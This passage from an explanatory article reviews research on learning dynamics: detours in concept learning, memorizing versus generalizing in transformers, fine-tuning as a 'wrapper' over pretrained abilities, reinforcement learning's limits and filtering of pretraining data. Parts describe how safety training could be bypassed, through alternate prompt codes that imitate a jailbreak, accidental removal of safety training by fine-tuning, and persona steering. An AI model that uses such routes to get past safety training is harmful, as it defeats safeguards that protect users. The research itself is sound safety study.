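To get a detour, Yang and colleagues added a second layer. They used a network whose output is U·Uᵀ·x, where x is the input and U is the table that training adjusts. The product W = U·Uᵀ still acts as a single table, but now its entries affect one another's growth. The right final values are 1 for the entries that link each concept to itself and 0 for the cross entries, which leak one concept into another. At the start all of them are tiny, and with the numbers above their equation gives these growth rates:

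| Entry of W | Early growth rate | Correct final value |
|---|---|---|
| Strong concept to itself | 4.0 | 1 |
| Cross entry between the concepts | 2.5 | 0 |
| Weak concept to itself | 1.0 | 1 |

The cross entry grows faster than the weak concept's own entry. If it happens to start positive, it adds some of the strong input to the weak output. Both outputs rise, and the path moves toward the right answer. But the network is producing the weak concept only because the strong one is present, as if small things tended to be blue.

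That shortcut gives wrong answers on the training points that contain only the strong concept. Once the strong concept's own entry is close to 1, correcting these errors outweighs the cross entry's growth, and the cross entry starts to shrink at a rate of (a₂ − a₁)/2, or about 0.75. The weak output falls with it, so the path turns towards the strong training cluster and the error on the test point rises, even though the training loss keeps falling.

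Meanwhile, the weak concept's own entry grows slowly from almost nothing. Once it is large, the weak output rises again, this time because of the correct entry, and the path returns to the test point.

The detour was strongest with few dimensions, where the cross entries that matter are more likely to all start out positive. With 64 dimensions, the error only fell more slowly for a while. Models with three or four concepts can go through several rises and falls, but the researchers had to choose the signals and random starting points carefully to show this. If a cross entry starts too large, or two signals are too similar, the cross entry can push the weak concept's own entry down to zero before that entry has grown, and the network then never learns the full combination.

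To test the prediction, the team trained diffusion models on circles of two sizes and colours, again leaving out small blue ones. The path bent towards the concept with the stronger signal, then returned to the right answer. Averaged over five runs, the error in concept space fell, rose and fell again. Progress also slowed roughly exponentially towards the end, as the theory predicts. These results support the theory's account of the path, but the researchers did not check the diffusion models' internals for anything like a cross entry, so the mechanism in those models is still a guess.

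Their formulas also lend some support to the simpler explanation of hidden capabilities, although Yang and colleagues do not make this argument. In the one-layer network, doubling the weak concept's input gives the correct output after 1.4 time units, while an ordinary input takes 4.6 units to get within 10%. The larger input just makes up for a weak response, so nothing is hidden in this network. In the two-layer network, the response grows exponentially from a tiny value, so exaggerated inputs would fail for a long time and then start to work fairly suddenly. This closely resembles what happened in the diffusion model. The simpler explanation does not account for the successful swaps of the input module, or for why ordinary prompts kept failing until the end of some runs.

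### Memorizing and generalizing in transformers

The group has since studied a similar change of strategy in in-context learning, where a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024), Park, Lubana and colleagues, with Tanaka as last author, trained small transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. A model can memorize the training chains and infer which one produced the sequence in its prompt. It can also generalize by counting how often one symbol follows another in the prompt, which works even for chains it wasn't trained on.

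With fewer than about 64 training chains, the models did well on those chains and badly on new ones. Above that number, they did almost equally well on both. With 128 chains, the ability to handle new chains appeared after roughly 600 training steps but then began to fade, as the error on new chains rose again while the error on the training chains did not.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Daniel Wurgaft and Lubana led the work, and Tanaka is a co-author. For a model trained for N steps on D different tasks, they write the log odds of memorizing over generalizing as

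η = γ·N^(1−α)·ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β.

ΔL is how much better memorizing predicts the training data, and ΔK^β stands for how much more complex memorizing is. They estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs. The numbers α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the models' behaviour.

Early in training the complexity term dominates, so the model generalizes. The advantage of memorizing grows with every step and eventually outweighs that term, so the model shifts to memorizing. Training on more tasks makes memorizing more complex, which delays the shift and can keep a model generalizing at a point where it would otherwise have memorized.

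With only those three fitted numbers, the formula predicted transformers' outputs very well in three artificial settings: drawing balls from urns, fitting straight-line relationships and classifying items. In the straight-line setting, it accounted for 97% of the variation on average. It also correctly predicted that the time before memorizing takes over grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. Wider networks memorized more. The main limitation is that these settings allow only two serious strategies, while a model trained on ordinary text could have many more.

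Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, reproduced the Markov chain results without Tanaka, though Reddy also co-authored the Wurgaft paper. They traced which parts of the network carry out each strategy and found evidence for two thresholds in the number of chains. Below the lower threshold, the network memorizes without ever learning to count transitions. Between the two, it generalizes well for a while and then memorizes. Above the upper threshold, it seems to keep generalizing however long it trains, probably because it cannot reliably store and retrieve so many chains. Wurgaft and colleagues instead emphasize a penalty on complexity, and they saw a slow drift towards memorizing even with many tasks. Very long training runs near the upper threshold would help distinguish the two explanations.

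Tanaka's group has also studied real language models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, including Tanaka, combined the two kinds of intervention used in the hidden-capability experiments, changing both the prompt and the internal activity. They gave the models examples of answers from an undesirable personality, such as a narcissistic one, and measured when the models started to answer the same way. Each example acts like evidence for that personality, and changing the internal activity acts like changing the personality's probability before any examples. The two effects add up on a log-odds scale, so near the tipping point a few more examples or a slightly larger change to the internal activity can abruptly alter the model's answers.

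## What fine-tuning changes in a pretrained model

A chatbot that stops producing harmful text after fine-tuning may still be able to produce it, just as Park and colleagues' image models had abilities that ordinary prompts did not reveal. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked whether fine-tuning deletes old abilities, adds new ones or only hides the old ones.

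Lubana conceived the project, with input from Robert Kirk. Samyak Jain led most of the experiments, and Kirk ran the ones on children's stories. David Krueger was the main senior adviser. Tanaka was one of four other advisers and helped design the figures.

Lubana and Tanaka already had reason to doubt that fine-tuning changes much. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) showed that an image classifier that relies on a misleading cue, such as a small box whose position reveals the correct label, can keep relying on it after ordinary fine-tuning.

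### Capabilities and wrappers

Jain and colleagues split each input into a part that names the task and a part that holds the data. In their definition, a model has a capability if a linear readout (a weighted sum of the activity at some layer) gives the right answer for every input of that task within a stated range. The range matters because a circuit built for 8-bit addition can add, but only 8-bit numbers. The model doesn't have to output the right answer, so this standard is looser than the one in the image experiments, where the model had to be able to draw the picture.

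Suppose the old capability computes f(x) and fine-tuning adds a step g, so the model outputs g(f(x)). The old capability is strongly relevant if g(f(x)) is right for the whole new task, and weakly relevant if it is right for the fine-tuning examples but fails elsewhere. For example, if a model has to continue a film review in the same tone, recognising the reviewer's opinion is strongly relevant. Spotting negative words is only weakly relevant, because a phrase like "definitely not bad" would mislead the model.

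When the old capability was only weakly relevant, the researchers could often find g, which they call a wrapper, in a few specific parts of the network.

### Counting a's and b's

The main experiments used a transformer with about 3 million parameters. The team pretrained it on five tasks with strings from an artificial grammar. One task was to count how often a letter occurs. In one version, 99.9% of the counting questions were about the letter a and 0.1% were about b. The model learned to count a's perfectly but got only 27% of the questions about b's right.

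The team then fine-tuned the model to count b's in strings that always had exactly one more b than a. The model could count the b's, or it could take a shortcut by counting the a's and adding one. For a string with 4 a's and 5 b's, both methods give 5. For a string with 4 a's and 2 b's, the shortcut gives 5, but the correct answer is 2.

The researchers mainly used two learning rates, "medium" and "small", about a tenth and a hundredth of the average pretraining rate. After 10,000 steps at the small rate, the model was right on 99.9% of test strings with the coincidence and on none without it, so it had learned the shortcut.

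Fine-tuning could also add an ability. When the coincidence was absent from the fine-tuning strings, the medium learning rate raised the model's accuracy on b's to 99.8%, while the small rate raised it only to 52%. So the small rate tends to produce wrappers partly because it is too low for the model to develop much new ability in the time allowed.

In another version, pretraining included many questions about b's, and the model could count them almost perfectly before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning at the medium rate preserved this ability when a fifth of the strings lacked the coincidence. But when every string had it, fine-tuning pushed the model towards the shortcut, and accuracy on strings without the coincidence fell from 99.9% to about 20%.

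### Looking for the old ability

The model that learned the shortcut at the small learning rate appeared, from its answers, to have forgotten its old task. On strings without the coincidence, its accuracy on a's fell from 100% to 2%.

The researchers then calculated which neurons (here, rows of a weight matrix) raised the error on the old task most, and deleted them. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's and lowered accuracy on the new task. They also studied transformers whose parameters they set by compiling a hand-written counting program. In one such transformer, deleting a single parameter after fine-tuning on the coincidence raised accuracy on the old task by more than 60 percentage points.

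This is the paper's best evidence for wrappers. The researchers used the right answers to choose which rows to set to zero, but zeroing a few rows seems unlikely to have created the ability to count.

They also trained linear probes on the activity after each of the network's six blocks. In most cases the probes could read the number of a's about as well as in the pretrained model. This is less surprising when the model uses the shortcut, since it must count the a's before it can add one. The probes read the count better as more of the fine-tuning strings had the coincidence.

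In the last main test, reverse fine-tuning, the team retrained the model on its old task and timed the recovery. As a control, they took a model pretrained to count b's and fine-tuned it to count a's.

| Model | Steps needed to count a's well |
|---|---|
| Pretrained on many questions about both letters, then fine-tuned on b's | 100 to 1,000 |
| Pretrained almost only on a's, then fine-tuned on b's | about 3,000 |
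| Control, pretrained on b's | 4,500, and only at the medium rate |

The first model recovered far faster than the control. The second model, in which fine-tuning had hidden the old ability most thoroughly, needed only a third fewer steps than the control. That difference would not prove much without the pruning results.

Jain and colleagues also imitated a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training. During pretraining, three codes were used as instructions to count. One appeared with any letter, and the other two appeared only with a. After fine-tuning on b's with the first code, the model could no longer count a's when given that code, but it still counted them perfectly when given either of the others if pretraining had included enough questions about b's.

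In a harsher test, they trained the model to give the number of b's whenever it was asked about a's, to see if this would remove the old ability. The ability came back about as quickly as it did after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Higher learning rates

The paper's claim that fine-tuning "rarely alters" old capabilities depends on the learning rate. After fine-tuning at the small rate, pruning exposed a wrapper regardless of how many strings had the coincidence. At the medium rate, pruning exposed one only if some strings had the coincidence, and at the large rate tested in the appendix, ten times the medium one, only if all of them did. The probes also recovered the old count less accurately after fine-tuning at the medium rate when the old capability was only weakly relevant, and the large rate reduced their accuracy further.

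Among models fine-tuned at the large learning rate, the grammar models recovered after reverse fine-tuning, but the compiled counting model did not. These results are hard to compare because the team used different optimizers for the two kinds of model, and the "large" rate was 0.0001 for one and 0.1 for the other.

Another compiled model sorted letters in an early layer and read off the letter at a given rank in a later layer. The researchers fine-tuned it to report a different rank. At the lowest learning rate, the model kept the sorting step, changed only the reading step and reached 91% accuracy. A rate ten times higher damaged the sorting step, and accuracy was only 28.5%. At the highest rate, a thousand times the lowest, the sorting step was also damaged but accuracy reached 99%, so the model had apparently found a new way to do the task.

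So the finding applies to fine-tuning at low learning rates. It is still useful, because developers commonly fine-tune at learning rates 10 to 1,000 times lower than in pretraining.

### Stories without plot twists

Kirk's experiments used models with 91 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models could follow instructions such as "include a twist". The team tried to remove that ability by fine-tuning on one of three kinds of data: stories without twists, stories without twists but with the "twist" instruction attached, or stories with foreshadowing and the "twist" instruction attached. They then trained the models on twists again. The control was a model that had never seen a story with a twist.

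A classifier with 92% accuracy judged how many of the new stories had one:

| Fine-tuning method and rate | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No twists, medium | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| No twists, small | 69% | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| False "twist" labels, medium | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| False "twist" labels, small | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
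| Foreshadowing labelled "twist", medium | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Foreshadowing labelled "twist", small | 50% | 81% | 62% | 81% |
| Control, never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The appendix does not give the number of stories used to calculate each percentage. But every percentage except the 82% matches a multiple of one sixteenth after rounding, which suggests 16 stories for each. If so, the gap between 44% and 31% after 30 steps is only two stories, and the dip from 88% to 50% in one row may be mostly noise.

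The average across the six fine-tuned models is more convincing, at 73% after 30 steps against 31% for the control. But some of them started ahead, because leaving out twists had not stopped them from writing twists. The two models with false labels are a fairer test, because they started level with the control and were still well ahead after 300 steps.

The loss on stories with twists is better evidence than these small samples. It fell within 30 to 300 steps in the fine-tuned models, and the control's loss never got as low. Probes also showed that fine-tuning had removed only a little of the information about whether a story had a twist.

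### Does this apply to safety training?

Jain and colleagues warn that a developer could remove a model's safety training by accident, just by fine-tuning it on a task that seems unrelated. Their experiments do not test this directly, because they brought the old abilities back by retraining on the old tasks. The warning follows if safety training is a thin wrapper and if the unrelated task happens to reward what lies beneath it. They cite more realistic work in support, including a 2023 paper by Xiangyu Qi and others called *Fine-tuning aligned language models compromises safety, even when users do not intend to!*

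A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so probes alone cannot show that a model could still do its old task. The pruning tests settle this for counting, but the researchers report no such test for the stories.

A bigger gap is that Jain and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning from human feedback, though they name it as one of the main ways to make models safe. In reinforcement learning, which companies also use, a model produces its own answers and training makes the ones that score well more likely.

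Fine-tuning on a task as narrow as counting b's may also be unusual. *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that narrow fine-tuning changes a model's internal activity enough to reveal what it was trained on, even in the first few words of unrelated text. The post also questions whether these models are realistic stand-ins for models with broader training.

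### The same mechanism in a larger model

At about the same time, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) found something similar in Llama-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, they gave the model sentences that placed objects in seven boxes, then asked what was in one of them. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic were right 82% of the time, even though arithmetic has no obvious connection to the task.

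The researchers found 72 attention heads (the components that move information between words) that could do the task in Llama without help from the other heads. In the two arithmetic models, the same heads achieved 88% and 89% of full performance and worked the same way, by passing along the position of the right object. Copying the heads' activity from a fine-tuned model into Llama made Llama better at the task.

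When Prakash and colleagues searched the arithmetic models from scratch, they found larger circuits, of 175 heads, that included roughly all of the original 72. Fine-tuning had improved the old mechanism and added to it.

The choice of task may also have favoured this result. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues point out that earlier studies, including this one, chose tasks that the pretrained model already did well. There is less need for fine-tuning to build something new on such tasks, so they designed mathematical tasks on which fine-tuning brings large gains.

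### Reinforcement learning: new abilities or better selection?

Researchers have had much the same argument about reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming. Usually, a model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether models trained this way can solve problems the original model could not.

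They used a score called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. When k is large, this score can be high even if the model rarely succeeds on a single attempt. By the formula from the toy model of delays, a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts.

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version with 128 attempts at each. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Training on a stronger model's outputs did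 add new ways of reasoning.

With hundreds of tries, a model could also reach a right answer by luck, so the team read the reasoning for some of the hardest problems each model had solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion with a stricter score, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are right. On this score, reinforcement learning helped regardless of the number of attempts. Yue and colleagues' own check suggests otherwise, but covered only a few dozen problems.

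There is also a theoretical reason to expect a limit, since a model that never produces a right answer never earns a reward to learn from. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can get past this limit by improving the individual steps, which the model already gets right some of the time. A model that gets each step right half the time will solve a ten-step problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will solve the ten-step problem about 60% of the time.

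Whether that is a new ability depends partly on the definition, as it did for the small blue triangles. No single step is new, but the model now solves problems it almost never would have solved before. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads that emerge during this kind of training, cites 2026 work by Morris and others suggesting that the gains come less from new knowledge than from activating or rearranging what the model already has.

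Yue and colleagues tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters and the training methods of early 2025. They suggest that longer training, or letting models act in an environment over many turns, might produce the new abilities they did not find. Their result therefore does not establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

### Leaving material out of pretraining

If fine-tuning mostly covers abilities up, a developer could instead try to keep a model from learning them at all. The TinyStories control was a small test of this. It took 3,000 steps to write twists in 81% of its stories, while four of the six fine-tuned models reached that level within 30. Leaving out the twists slowed the model down but didn't stop it from learning to write them.

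*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering the pretraining data of open-weight large language models builds in safeguards that resist tampering. This resistance matters most for open-weight models because anyone can download them, and their developers cannot stop users from fine-tuning them. However, as with the small blue triangles, a model might still combine harmless parts that the filter left in into something harmful.
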